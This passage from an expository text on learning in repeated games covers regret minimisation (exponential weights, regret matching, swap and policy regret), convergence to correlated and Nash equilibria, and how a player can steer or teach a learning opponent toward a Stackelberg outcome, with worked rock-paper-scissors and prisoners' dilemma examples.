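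The random answers prevent contradictions. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program is more likely to show heads than tails, then shows whichever side the oracle says is less likely. Any definite answer would be wrong. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program shows heads half the time, and the answer is consistent. An opponent who tries to defeat Ann's forecasts by doing the opposite therefore ends up choosing as if by a coin toss, and Ann can learn to forecast those odds.

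The class consists of every strategy that a program with access to the oracle can carry out, including everything an ordinary program can do. Since programs can be listed one by one, Ann can give each strategy a positive probability. Her best response to these beliefs is also in the class, because a program can use the oracle to find which of her actions has the higher expected payoff. Every player's beliefs then contain a grain of truth, so Wyeth and colleagues can apply Kalai and Lehrer's theorem to any repeated game with computable payoffs. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future end up showing each side about half the time.

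Nachbar's theorem doesn't rule this out because the class isn't neutral in his sense. It includes random strategies that no deterministic strategy in the class can imitate, even in the loose sense of always picking an action the random strategy might have picked. Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply because the payoffs must be computable and can't be shifted by arbitrary random amounts. The oracle's answers also affect the players' beliefs, and can shift them so that two actions have exactly equal value.

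Wyeth and colleagues extend the result to players who don't know what game they are in, or even that there are other players. These players use Thompson sampling, in which a player randomly picks a possible description of her situation according to her current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. The probability that each player is close to best-responding approaches 1. Thompson sampling makes a player try things she would otherwise avoid, so Ann would eventually discover that Bob cooperates whatever she does. If he held a grudge instead, she would probably discover that too, but would lose his cooperation by doing so. The guarantee covers only how well she does from then on.

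No ordinary program can be a reflective oracle. A program can approximate some of these oracles by repeatedly correcting its answers, but it can't determine when an answer is final. The theorem also requires all the players to use the same oracle, since different oracles may answer the ambiguous questions differently. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people, though they suggest that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture.

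Ann will learn to predict what Bob does even if he doesn't share her oracle, provided he follows a rule, however foolish, that an ordinary program could carry out. But she spreads her initial beliefs over infinitely many strategies, so a complicated one may start with such a small probability that she needs a very long time to find it.

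## Learning from regret, without a model of the opponent

A player can also improve without working out what her opponent is doing. She records what each of her actions would have earned against his actual moves, and plays the ones that would have earned more with greater frequency. Shoham and colleagues call this model-free learning. She doesn't need a list of his possible strategies, so she can't leave out the true one. Some simple rules of this kind guarantee a minimum payoff against any opponent.

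### Two measures of regret

Let a_t be the action she took in round t, and u_t(a) the payoff that action a would have earned against her opponent's actual move in that round. Her average regret after n rounds is

R = (1/n) × [the largest value, over all actions a, of Σ (u_t(a) − u_t(a_t))]

Her average swap regret is

S = (1/n) × [the largest value, over all replacement rules f, of Σ (u_t(f(a_t)) − u_t(a_t))]

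where f replaces every use of each action with some action, possibly the same one. S is never smaller than R, because f may replace everything with a single action.

Swap regret can be much larger than regret. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player makes each throw 30 times in 90 rounds, and her opponent matches her every time. She earns 0. Any single throw would also have earned 0 against his 30 rocks, 30 papers and 30 scissors, so her regret is 0. But if she had thrown paper whenever she threw rock, scissors whenever she threw paper, and rock whenever she threw scissors, she would have won all 90 rounds, so her swap regret is 1 a round. The two fictitious players in the last section who kept making the same throw as each other have the same problem.

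### Why she has to randomise

No deterministic rule can keep regret low against every opponent. If her opponent knows the rule, he can work out her next throw and beat it, so she loses 1 every round. Whatever he throws, one of rock, paper and scissors wins, one ties and one loses, so their payoffs sum to 0. At least one of them, played every round, would therefore have earned a total of 0 or more, and her regret averages at least 1 a round however long they play. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives the general version, in which the opponent exploits a deterministic rule the same way Nachbar's opponent exploits forecasting rules. If she randomises, her opponent can't be sure of her next throw, even if he knows her rule and all her past throws.

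### Exponential weights and regret matching

According to Hartline, the rule called exponential weights comes from work that computer scientists published in the 1990s. It works as follows.

1. Give every action a weight of 1.
2. Choose each action with a probability equal to its share of the total weight.
3. After the round, multiply each action's weight by (1 + ε)^(u/h), where u is the payoff it would have earned, h is the range of payoffs and ε is the learning rate. Then go back to step 2.

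Payoffs must be between 0 and h, so in rock-paper-scissors a loss counts as 0, a tie as 1 and a win as 2. With ε = 3, a win multiplies a weight by 4, a tie doubles it and a loss leaves it unchanged. This ε is far too high for real use, but it makes the arithmetic easy.

*A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2000) describes another rule, regret matching, which has no learning rate to set. For each action, the player adds up how much more she would have earned by always choosing it. She then chooses among the actions with positive totals, with probabilities proportional to those totals. If no total is positive, she can choose any action.

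The table shows both rules against an opponent who throws rock, rock and scissors. The regret matcher happens to throw scissors, paper and paper. Each cell lists the values for rock, paper and scissors in that order.

| His throw | Weights | Next probabilities, exponential weights | Total regrets | Next probabilities, regret matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 2, 4, 1 | 29%, 57%, 14% | 1, 2, 0 | 33%, 67%, 0% |
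| Rock | 4, 16, 1 | 19%, 76%, 5% | 0, 2, −2 | 0%, 100%, 0% |
| Scissors | 16, 16, 2 | 47%, 47%, 6% | 2, 2, −1 | 50%, 50%, 0% |

In the last row, for example, the regret matcher has lost, won and lost, for a total of −1. Always throwing rock would have earned 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, so her regret for not throwing rock is 2.

After two rocks, regret matching makes her throw paper for certain, and an opponent who knew the rule would throw scissors. She would then regret not throwing rock and go back to mixing. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that her average regret still approaches zero whatever her opponent does. They trace this kind of guarantee to James Hannan, who published the first one in 1957.

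### How many rounds the guarantee takes

Exponential weights earns, on average, at least (1 − ε) times the total of the best single action, minus (h/ε) × ln k, where k is the number of actions. A high ε costs her more because she overreacts to noise, and a low ε costs her more because she takes longer to find the best action. The best action's total is at most hn, so her average regret is at most εh + h ln k/(εn). This is smallest when ε is √(ln k / n), which gives the bound

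average regret ≤ 2h√(ln k / n)

In rock-paper-scissors, h is 2 and k is 3, so she needs about 7,000 rounds to guarantee an average regret below 0.05. The right ε is then about 0.0125, so a win raises a throw's weight by only 1.25%. Halving the regret takes four times as many rounds. In one of Billings's 1,000-throw matches, she is guaranteed only to finish no more than 133 points behind the best single throw, which is too loose to be much use in a contest. Adding actions has a smaller effect, since with 100 actions instead of 3 she would need only about four times as many rounds.

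She may see only her own payoff, not what her other actions would have earned. Hartline explains how she can estimate the rest. She divides the payoff she received by her probability of choosing that action, and records 0 for every other action. If she chose paper with probability 1/4 and earned 2, she records 8 for paper. She records a nonzero figure for paper only a quarter of the time, so her estimate is right on average. She also has to try every action occasionally, or a few estimates could become very large. The best bound Hartline gives for this version is 2.63h√(k ln k / n), which raises the 7,000 rounds to about 36,500.

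These are worst cases. Against a stationary opponent she can usually learn much faster by throwing whatever would have earned the most so far, as a fictitious player does. Hartline notes that this is optimal when each round's payoffs come independently from the same unknown distribution. Against the rock-lover, the chance that rock looks better than paper after 200 throws is below 1%, and she loses fewer than ten points on average to early mistakes, however long the match. Exponential weights with an ε of 0.0125 takes about 1,500 throws to make paper ten times as likely as rock. If two actions are almost equally good, she needs longer to tell them apart, but she loses little by choosing the wrong one.

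Some regret is also bad luck. If her opponent throws at random 7,000 times, every strategy earns 0 on average, but one of the three throws, played every time, would typically have earned about 70 points. Hart and Mas-Colell say this kind of chance variation is why no rule can guarantee a faster rate than 1/√n.

### What she can secure alone

Low regret also keeps her from falling far below her security level. A security strategy earns at least that level against every move. Its payoff is an average of the payoffs of the actions it mixes, so at least one of those actions would have done as well over the match. With low regret, she does nearly as well as the best single action.

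After 7,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, she can therefore expect to average at least −0.05 a throw against an opponent who knows her rule and tries to hurt her. Against the rock-lover, she can expect at least 0.20, since paper earns 0.25. Equilibrium play would earn an expected 0 against both. She accepts an expected loss of up to 350 points over the match for the chance to exploit any habits her opponent has.

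The guarantee covers only habits that a single action can exploit. Against the man who cycles through rock, paper and scissors, every single throw earns 0, so she might earn nothing from someone she could beat every time. (An opponent who knows that she follows a regret rule may also be able to steer her play to his advantage, at least in games that aren't zero-sum.)

### What happens if everyone does it

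If all the players keep their regret low, their record of play comes close to a coarse correlated equilibrium. Hartline's proof uses an imaginary mediator, who picks a past round at random and tells each player to repeat what she did in it. If a player decides beforehand to ignore the mediator and always choose action a, her expected gain is exactly her average regret for not always choosing a. So when nobody has any regret, nobody gains by deciding this in advance. If the players also have no swap regret, they can't gain by deviating even after hearing the advice, and the record is a correlated equilibrium.

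In a two-player zero-sum game, if both players have low average regret, their average strategies are close to equilibrium strategies. Suppose each player's average regret is 0.05. Then Row couldn't have earned more than 0.05 above her actual average by playing one fixed strategy against Column's overall frequencies, and the same is true of Column. The exploitabilities of their two average strategies therefore add up to at most 0.1. With exponential weights, halving this total never takes more than about four times as many rounds, whereas with fictitious play it can take hundreds of times as many.

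Hart and Mas-Colell's main result concerns a different form of regret matching, which keeps swap regret low. The player calculates what she would have gained by playing each alternative every time she played her most recent action. She switches to each better alternative with a probability proportional to her average gain, and otherwise repeats her last action. In the example above, her last throw was paper. Replacing both papers with rock would have gained her 1 point in total, or 1/3 a round, and replacing them with scissors would have lost her a point. If she divides average gains by 5 to get probabilities, she throws rock with probability 1/15 and paper with probability 14/15.

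If everyone follows this rule, the record of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria with probability 1, though it may not settle on any one of them. The rule must leave some chance of repeating an action, because otherwise two people who need to choose the same action but start with different ones could both switch every round and never match.

A player who uses this rule alone has no such protection, since Hart and Mas-Colell point out that opponents who know it could keep her regrets positive. She needs a more elaborate rule, such as the one Hartline takes from Blum and Mansour, in which she runs a separate copy of exponential weights for each action. The copy for heads advises her what to do when she would otherwise show heads. Suppose the heads copy recommends heads 80% of the time and the tails copy recommends it 40% of the time. She then shows heads with the probability p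 that is consistent with this advice, so p = 0.8p + 0.4(1 − p), which gives p = 2/3. Each copy learns from the round in proportion to how likely she was to use it. The bound on swap regret is 2h√(k ln k / n), so in rock-paper-scissors she needs about 21,000 rounds instead of 7,000 to guarantee 0.05.

### Averages can settle while play keeps cycling

These results hold even if the players' choices never settle down from round to round. Hartline's example is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which both players lose 6 when they tie. In its only Nash equilibrium, they choose uniformly at random, tie a third of the time and each lose 2 a round on average.

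Suppose instead that the players take turns switching to whatever beats the other's last throw. Row starts with rock and Column with scissors. Column switches to paper, Row to scissors, Column to rock, Row to paper, Column to scissors and Row back to rock, and the cycle repeats. Whoever switched last wins the round, so each player wins half the time and averages 0.

The six pairs of different throws occur equally often, and this record is a correlated equilibrium. Suppose a mediator draws a pair of throws from it and tells Row to throw paper. Row then knows that Column is equally likely to have been told rock or scissors. Paper earns her 0 on average, rock −2.5 and scissors −3.5, so she follows the instruction. Each player makes each throw a third of the time, as in the Nash equilibrium, but both do better because they never tie.

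### Why Nash equilibrium is hard to reach

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call a learning rule uncoupled if the way a player adjusts her strategy doesn't depend on the other players' payoffs. Regret matching and fictitious play are both uncoupled. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that, among rules in which strategies change smoothly in response to everyone's current strategies, no uncoupled rule always leads to a Nash equilibrium, even in games that have only one.

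In one of their examples, Ann wants to show a different side of her coin from Bob, Bob from Carol, and Carol from Ann. In the only equilibrium, all three toss their coins. Ann's equilibrium probability of heads has to make Carol indifferent between heads and tails, so it depends on Carol's payoffs. If Carol's payoffs were slightly different, it might be 51%, while Bob and Carol would still toss fair coins.

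Ann's rule doesn't use Carol's payoffs, so it must respond the same way in both games. To stay at the equilibrium of the second game, it has to leave her at 51% when the others are at 50%. It must then also leave her there in the original game, where her equilibrium probability is 50%. The same argument applies to all three players, so no player's rule moves her back when she alone has drifted away from 50%. Hart and Mas-Colell show that, as a result, some small disturbances grow instead of dying out.

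They contrast this with Aumann and Brandenburger's earlier result that rational players who know their own payoffs and each other's strategies must be in equilibrium. An uncoupled rule can use exactly this information, but it can't guarantee that players who start out of equilibrium will reach one.

Random search avoids the problem. Hart and Mas-Colell's *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* shows that players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds are sure to reach a pure equilibrium if the game has one. For example, each player might repeat her action if nobody changed actions between the last two rounds and hers was a best response, and otherwise choose at random. Once they play a pure equilibrium twice in a row, they keep playing it. But this takes around 10,000 rounds with two players, ten actions each and one pure equilibrium, and everybody has to follow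 the rule.

Computation is another obstacle. Hartline describes a result from the 2000s that, under standard assumptions about computational difficulty, no method finds a Nash equilibrium in reasonable time in every two-player game. Under those assumptions, no simple learning rule can always reach an equilibrium quickly either, because simulating players who used it would be such a method. Correlated equilibria don't have this problem, because linear programming finds them quickly.

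### Which rules settle in zero-sum games

Two-player zero-sum games avoid both obstacles, because linear programming solves them and a player who knows her own payoffs also knows her opponent's. Hart and Mas-Colell note that some uncoupled rules converge in these games.

Exponential weights can move players away from equilibrium. Suppose both players use it in ordinary matching pennies, see each other's probabilities, and raise an action's weight by about 10% for each point it would have won. If Column's chance of showing heads is slightly above 50%, Row's chance rises by a tenth of the excess, and if Row's is slightly above 50%, Column's falls by a tenth of the excess. The two probabilities therefore circle around the equilibrium of 50%, and their distance from it grows by about 0.5% a round. Bailey and Piliouras proved in 2018 that exponential weights moves players away from equilibrium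 in any zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses every action.

The drift reverses if both players count the latest round twice and take back the extra count a round later. The distance then shrinks by about 0.5% a round. Daskalakis and Panageas proved soon afterwards that this version, called optimistic, converges in zero-sum games with a single equilibrium if the learning rate is low enough. Both players have to use it, so it has no added benefit against an opponent who plays differently.

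### When his moves depend on hers

The most serious objection to regret is that it treats the opponent's moves as fixed. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that regret compares the player's result with an impossible situation, in which she plays something else but her opponent still reacts to what she actually did. She could even keep her regret low by forever repeating an action that makes her opponent ruin the next round whatever she does, because all her alternatives would look as bad as her actual choice.

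In the prisoners' dilemma with the payoffs used earlier (2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 3 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator), defecting earns 1 more than cooperating against either move. A player's average regret is therefore the share of rounds in which she cooperated. To keep it below 0.05, she has to defect more than 95% of the time, whoever she is playing.

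This is bad advice against tit-for-tat, which copies her last move. Policy regret compares her payoff with what she would have earned by taking the same action from the start, including the effect on her opponent's moves. If u_t(a_1, …, a_t) is her payoff in round t given everything she has done so far, her average policy regret is

P = (1/n) × [the largest value, over all actions a, of Σ u_t(a, …, a) − Σ u_t(a_1, …, a_t)]

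The table shows what happens in a long match against tit-for-tat.

| Share of rounds she cooperates | Average payoff | Average regret | Average policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two kinds of regret always add up to 1 here, so she can't keep both low. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that such conflicts exist in general. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) shows the same conflict for pairs of players. In its version of the prisoners' dilemma, two players who minimise ordinary regret end up defecting and get 0.2 each, while two who play tit-for-tat get 0.6 each.

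### What policy regret costs

No rule can keep policy regret low against every opponent. Suppose a player has two actions. She must start with at least one of them with probability one half or more. Arora, Dekel and Tewari imagine an opponent who punishes her forever if she starts with that action and never punishes her otherwise. Her expected average policy regret is then at least half the range of payoffs, whatever she does after the first round.

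They show that average policy regret can approach zero against opponents who remember only the last m rounds. The player divides the match into blocks, repeats one action throughout each block, and gives her learning rule only the block's average payoff. Her previous action can affect at most the first m rounds of each block, so if the blocks are long enough, the average shows how her opponent responds to the current action. With a rule whose total regret grows like √n, total policy regret grows like n^(2/3). Halving average policy regret therefore takes eight times as many rounds, whereas halving the rule's ordinary average regret takes four times as many.

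Tit-for-tat responds only to the previous round. By Hartline's bound, a player who sees only her own payoffs should choose blocks of about 180 rounds, and would need about 14 million rounds to guarantee an average policy regret below 0.05. For ordinary regret, she would need about 35,000. She would probably notice much sooner that blocks of cooperation earn 2 a round and blocks of defection earn 1, but the guarantee must also cover opponents whose behavior is much harder to work out.

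*How to Combine Expert (and Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment?*, by de Farias and Megiddo, gives an earlier method that also accounts for the long-term effect of a player's actions on her opponent. The method can bring about cooperation in the repeated prisoners' dilemma. According to Arora, Dekel and Tewari, its analysis assumes that she can learn the value of any action at any time by repeating it for long enough. This assumption is false against an opponent who cooperates until she defects and then defects forever.

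The conflict between the two kinds of regret can disappear if her opponent is also learning. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues show that if both players use stable low-regret rules, such as exponential weights, both also have low policy regret. A rule is stable if the last few rounds barely change what it does. Two such players still learn to defect in the prisoners' dilemma. Their policy regret is low because a short spell of cooperation by one would hardly affect the other.

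Policy regret also compares her only with someone who repeats a single action. Liu and colleagues let the comparison include strategies that respond to past play and change slowly over time. They prove that keeping regret low by this standard is impossible unless both the opponents and the comparison strategies have imperfect memories. Limiting how many rounds they remember isn't enough, because players can store information about the distant past in their own recent moves.

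Liu and colleagues therefore assume that memory fades, so that older rounds have less and less effect on a player's probabilities. This rules out exact tit-for-tat, which always cooperates after some histories and never does after others. In two-player games, the guarantee for their simplest algorithm holds only if no change in the history lowers the probability of any action, including defection, by more than an eighth of its value. If an opponent cooperates 90% of the time after cooperation, for example, his chance of defecting can rise from 10% to at most about 11.4% after a defection. In the prisoners' dilemma above, cooperating lowers her payoff by 1 now and raises her opponent's chance of cooperating in the next round by less than 7 percentage points, which adds less than 0.14 to her expected payoff. The effect on later rounds is smaller still, so she should defect.

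Another of their algorithms allows the opponent to react more sharply, as a tit-for-tat player who sometimes picks a move at random does. It requires him to change his strategy only slowly, and halving the regret can take 16 times as many rounds. The learner also has to keep track of every recent history separately. There are 4,096 possible histories of six rounds in the prisoners' dilemma, and more than half a million in rock-paper-scissors.

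## Playing against an opponent who is learning

If a player's opponent is learning from her play, her moves affect what he does next, and she can gain by choosing what he learns.

### Teaching with a dominated action

Shoham and colleagues illustrate this with the game below. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

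Down dominates Up because it earns the row player 1 more whatever the column player does. If she always plays Down, he will learn to reply with Left and she will earn 2 a round, but if she always plays Up, he will learn to reply with Right and she will earn 3. Shoham and colleagues conclude that learning and teaching are inseparable when several players are adapting to one another.

She can do better still by playing Up only as often as needed to keep him playing Right. Suppose he uses fictitious play. Each Up adds 2 to Right's lead over Left in his records, and each Down subtracts 1. If she has played Down 30 times, Right is 30 behind, and it takes 16 Ups to put it ahead by 2. In each of those 16 rounds she earns 1 instead of the 2 that Down would have earned against Left. After that, she can repeat Up, Down, Down forever. Right's lead goes from 2 to 4, 3 and back to 2, so he keeps playing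 Right, and she earns 3 + 4 + 4 = 11 every three rounds. She averages about 3.67 a round, 1.67 more than she was earning with Down, so she recovers the 16 points within ten rounds.

This average is the game's Stackelberg value, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. It is the most she can earn by committing to a strategy to which he then best-responds. If she commits to playing Up with probability p, Left earns him 1 − p on average and Right earns him 2p, so he prefers Right when p is above one third. She then earns 3p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − p, which increases as p falls towards one third. The Stackelberg value is at least as high as her payoff in any Nash equilibrium, and here the only equilibrium is Down and Left, where she earns 2.

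If she minimised ordinary regret, she would settle on Down and earn 2, just as she would settle on defecting against tit-for-tat. Up is dominated only if she ignores its effect on later rounds, though an observer who knew only the payoffs might think she was irrational to play it.

Teaching him helps her only if he responds. If he plays Left whatever she does, the one-third mix earns her 1.67 points a round, a third of a point less than Down. If he learns, the mix earns her 1.67 points more than Down. So she should try it if she thinks the chance that he is learning is more than one in six.

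His own gain depends on how often she plays Up. If she always plays Up, he earns 2, twice what he gets when she always plays Down. If she plays Up only a third of the time, he averages 0.67, so her teaching has left him worse off. He could refuse to play Right until she played Up more often, and he would lose almost nothing by doing so, since Left also earns him 0.67 against that mix. But then he would be teaching her, which a player who only learns from past play never does.

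### What she can count on

Fictitious play is easy to predict. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that, in a long enough match, a player can get as close as she likes to the Stackelberg value against any opponent whose average regret approaches zero, whatever learning rule he uses. The proof assumes that she knows her opponent's payoffs and that he has no action that another action always matches or beats.

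She plays a mix that makes his best reply better than the others by a small margin. Every other reply adds to his regret, and since his total regret is limited, he can't choose one often. In the teaching game, each Left adds 3p − 1 to his regret on average. If he uses exponential weights tuned for 10,000 rounds, the bound from the last section limits his total regret to about 333. So if she plays Up 40% of the time, each Left adds 0.2 on average, and he will play Left in at most about 1,665 rounds on average.

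A smaller margin earns her more when he plays Right but allows him to play Left more often. The table shows the mix with the best guarantee for matches of different lengths.

| Rounds | How often she plays Up | Average payoff she can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 2.72 |
| 10,000 | 48% | 3.37 |
| 1,000,000 | 38% | 3.57 |

These figures are worst cases, and a real opponent would usually learn faster. Still, in a short match she should give up some of the 3.67 to teach him emphatically.

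### Reputation with a patient player

An opponent may also learn by updating his beliefs about what kind of player he faces. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, study a long-run player who faces a series of opponents. Each opponent plays once, knows everything that happened before, and best-responds to what he expects. Each also thinks there is some chance, however small, that she is someone who always plays the pure action she would most like to commit to. As she becomes more patient, her lowest payoff in any Nash equilibrium approaches what that commitment would give her.

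In the teaching game the action is Up, which is worth 3. *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives a short proof, which I apply to this game. An opponent plays Left only if he thinks the chance of Up is at most one third. If she then plays Up, the probability that opponents assign to her always playing Up at least triples, because a committed player was certain to play it. If that probability starts at 1%, four such rounds raise it to at least 81%, and a fifth would raise it above 100%, which is impossible. So if she always plays Up, at most four opponents will play Left. If the probability starts at one in a million, at most 12 will.

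The same reasoning showed that Ann's forecasts of Bob must become accurate if her beliefs contain a grain of truth. Here the opponents are forecasting Ann, and she profits from their beliefs. Earning 1 instead of 3 in four rounds loses her 8 points in total. If she values each round at 99% of the one before, always playing Up earns her an average of at least 2.92. At 80%, the average could be as low as 1.82, which is less than the 2 she would get by playing Down every time. She doesn't have to play Up in equilibrium, but she could, so her equilibrium payoff can't be lower than what Up would earn.

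The opponents may suspect her of other habits too. They only have to expect her to play Up, and never have to become convinced that she is committed to it. Wolitzky writes that Fudenberg and Levine showed in 1992 that a reputation can also form around a mixed strategy. If the opponents give some probability to her playing Up 35% of the time, she can get close to 3.65, even though they see only her moves and not her probabilities.

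Reputation is harder to build when the opponents must act before they see anything. Levine and Fudenberg note that their result changes if the players don't move simultaneously, because some strategies of the player building the reputation may then look alike to her opponents. For example, a new shop can't show that its goods are good if customers expect them to be bad and never buy.

It is also harder if the opponent stays for the whole game and cares about the future. He may suspect that she will play Up only until he gives the reply she wants, and nothing she does before then can prove him wrong. Wolitzky gives an example from Cripps and Thomas (1997) in which two equally patient players each get 1 if both choose B and 0 otherwise. Each thinks there is a small chance that the other always chooses B. Both want the same thing, but in some equilibria they still earn almost nothing, because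 a patient player loses little by waiting for more evidence before responding.

A reputation may not last, either. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson showed in 2004 that if the opponents see her actions only through noisy signals, such as a product that sometimes breaks even when the firm has made it well, she eventually loses a reputation for any action that isn't a best response to theirs. Once they are nearly sure of her, one bad signal barely changes their minds, so she cheats occasionally, and over time the bad signals accumulate and destroy her reputation. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, which concerns her payoff from the start of the game, because the collapse may come so late that it hardly matters to a player who values later rounds less.

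### When her pupils are strangers to one another

Teaching an opponent benefits a player only if she meets him again or gains from what he does to others. Fudenberg and Levine use this to defend myopic learning rules. If players in a large population meet at random and anonymously, a player is unlikely to meet the same opponent again soon, or anyone he has influenced, so giving up payoff now to change his behaviour is a waste.

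Ellison (1997), in *Learning from Personal Experience*, finds that a rational player sometimes has a reason to look beyond the current round, even in a large population. He adds one rational player to a population whose members learn only from their own encounters, as in fictitious play. A member who has learned something new behaves differently towards the next people he meets, so changes in behaviour can spread by contagion.

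Rowena and Colin's game, in which matching on C gives twice the payoff of matching on D, shows how this might work. C is the better choice if more than a third of one's partners choose it. Suppose everyone has been choosing D. Someone who has met one D-player will switch to C after one encounter with the rational player, and will then choose C with his next partner. Changing the population in the other direction is harder, because someone who has met one C-player needs three encounters with D before he switches. Someone who has met ten D-players needs six encounters with C to switch, while someone who has met ten C-players needs 21 with D.

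Ellison finds such an asymmetry in two-player, two-action games, and the dynamics favour the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a game like this one, that is the equilibrium whose action, here C, does better against a partner who is equally likely to choose either action.

There is no such help in the teaching game. If a rational row player taught a stranger to play Right, the stranger would go on to meet other row players, who would play Down whatever he did, so the lesson would spread no further. They would earn 4 against him instead of 2, while she would have given up some of her own payoff to teach him.

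### Earning more than the Stackelberg value

In a long match against one opponent, a player can sometimes earn more than the Stackelberg value by changing her behaviour at the right moment. This works against what Deng and colleagues call mean-based learners, who rarely choose an action whose total payoff so far is well below that of the best action. Exponential weights and several other popular learning rules are mean-based.

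In their example, the row player has two actions and the learner has three. The row player's payoff comes first. The 0.1 stands for any small positive number.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

She wants Bottom and Right, which gives her 2. But if she commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, his best reply is Mid, and she loses 2 a round. If she plays Bottom half the time or less, she gets at most 0 on average when he plays Right, and always 0 when he plays Left. So the Stackelberg value is 0.

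Now suppose they play 1,000 rounds and he always chooses the action with the highest total so far. She plays Top for the first 500 rounds and Bottom for the last 500.

| Rounds | She plays | He plays | His totals at the end (Left, Mid, Right) | She earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 50, −500, 0 | 0 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0, −450, 0 | 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | −450, 0, 0 | 900 |

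The 500 rounds of Top leave Mid with a very low total. When she switches to Bottom, Mid immediately becomes his best reply, but its total takes the whole second half of the match to recover, so he plays Right in the meantime. She averages 0.9 a round, and her average would be closer to 1 if the 0.1 were smaller.

This trick works only if she knows when the match will end. If it went on longer, he would switch to Mid and she would lose 2 points a round for as long as she kept playing Bottom. To make him choose Left again, she would have to play Top 4,500 times against Right, losing 9,000 points. Her best option would probably be to alternate between Top and Bottom, which would keep her average at about 0.

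He has no regret by the ordinary measure, because he earned 0 over the match and no single action played in every round would have earned more. But his swap regret is 0.45 a round, because he would have earned another 450 by playing Mid every time he played Right.

### Learners who can't be steered any further

If the learner keeps his swap regret low, she can't average more than the Stackelberg value in the long run. Deng and colleagues prove this by sorting the rounds according to what he played. In the rounds where he played Right, low swap regret means that Right was close to a best reply to her frequencies in those rounds. Her average payoff over them is therefore at most about what she could have earned by committing to those frequencies, which can't be more than the Stackelberg value. The same is true of every other action he used.

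Low ordinary regret is enough if he has only two actions. His gain from swapping them would be the sum of his gains from always playing one and from always playing the other. If neither of those is large, the gain from swapping can't be large either. So 3.67 is the limit in the teaching game against any opponent with low regret, however she times her moves.

Mansour and colleagues proved a converse in 2022, as reported in *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions* (Rubinstein and Zhao, 2024). If a learning rule leaves substantial swap regret, there is some game in which an opponent can beat the Stackelberg value. Rubinstein and Zhao study auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays his own bid, a common format in online advertising. If a mean-based bidder's value for the item is fixed and his rival knows it, the rival can't earn more than the Stackelberg value.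 If the value varies from round to round and only the bidder knows it, in some auctions the rival can earn much more.

Protection from steering doesn't guarantee a good payoff. Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023) show in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* that, in almost every game without a pure Nash equilibrium, if both players keep their swap regret low, at least one would earn substantially more by committing to a Stackelberg strategy instead.

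In the modified Aumann–Maschler game, for example, Row gets 3 if she plays Top and Column plays Left, 1 if she plays Bottom and he plays Right, and nothing otherwise. Column gets 1 whenever Row gets nothing. Two players with low swap regret end up near the equilibrium, where Row plays Top half the time and averages 0.75. But if she plays Top 49% of the time, Column learns to play Left, and she averages 0.49 × 3 = 1.47. Her equilibrium strategy seemed hard to justify when the players met only once, but against a learner, a tiny change to it nearly doubles her payoff and leaves his about the same.

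In zero-sum games, the Stackelberg value is just the value of the game. A player's average payoff against a no-regret learner can exceed it by no more than the learner's average regret, so her gain per round disappears as the match gets longer. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) shows that she can do nearly as well as the best possible plan with a simple method. If she knows his learning rule, she can calculate his current probabilities and best-respond to them every round. Her expected payoff is then never below the value of the game, so her total is within his total regret of what the best possible plan would earn.

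### When she doesn't know what he wants

To teach someone, a player has to know which of her actions will produce the reply she wants. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) proves that if she knows only that the learner's average regret approaches zero, and not what his payoffs are, no method is sure to get her close to the Stackelberg value. This is true even if there are only two possibilities for his payoffs.

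Suppose that in the teaching game he gets either 2 or −1 from Up and Right. If it is −1, Left is always best for him, and she should play Down for 2. If it is 2, she should teach him to play Right. The only way to find out is to play Up and see how he responds, and she loses a point each time he plays Left. But even if his payoff is 2, a learner may play Left for a while and still keep his average regret low in the long run. If she gives up after a short trial, she may miss out on 1.67 points a round. If she spends a fixed share of the match on the trial and his payoff is −1, she loses that share of a point per round on average.

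She can solve this problem if she knows more about his learning rule. Suppose she knows that he uses exponential weights tuned for 10,000 rounds. If he likes Right, each Left he plays against Up adds 2 to his regret, and his expected regret can't exceed 333. So if he has played Left in reply to about 170 Ups in a row, she can be fairly confident that he doesn't like Right, and the test has lowered her average payoff per round over the match by less than 0.02. Zhang and colleagues give methods for two kinds of learner whose way of adjusting is at least partly known. In both, she first estimates his payoffs, then commits to a mix that leaves room for errors in the estimate.

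The search can still be very slow. Brown and colleagues show that in some games the number of rounds it takes grows exponentially with her number of actions if he is mean-based, but only polynomially if his swap regret is low. A mean-based learner responds to the whole history of her play, so after playing Down 1,000 times, she would have to play Up more than 500 times just to see whether he likes Right. The learners she can manipulate most easily once she understands them may therefore also take her the longest to understand.

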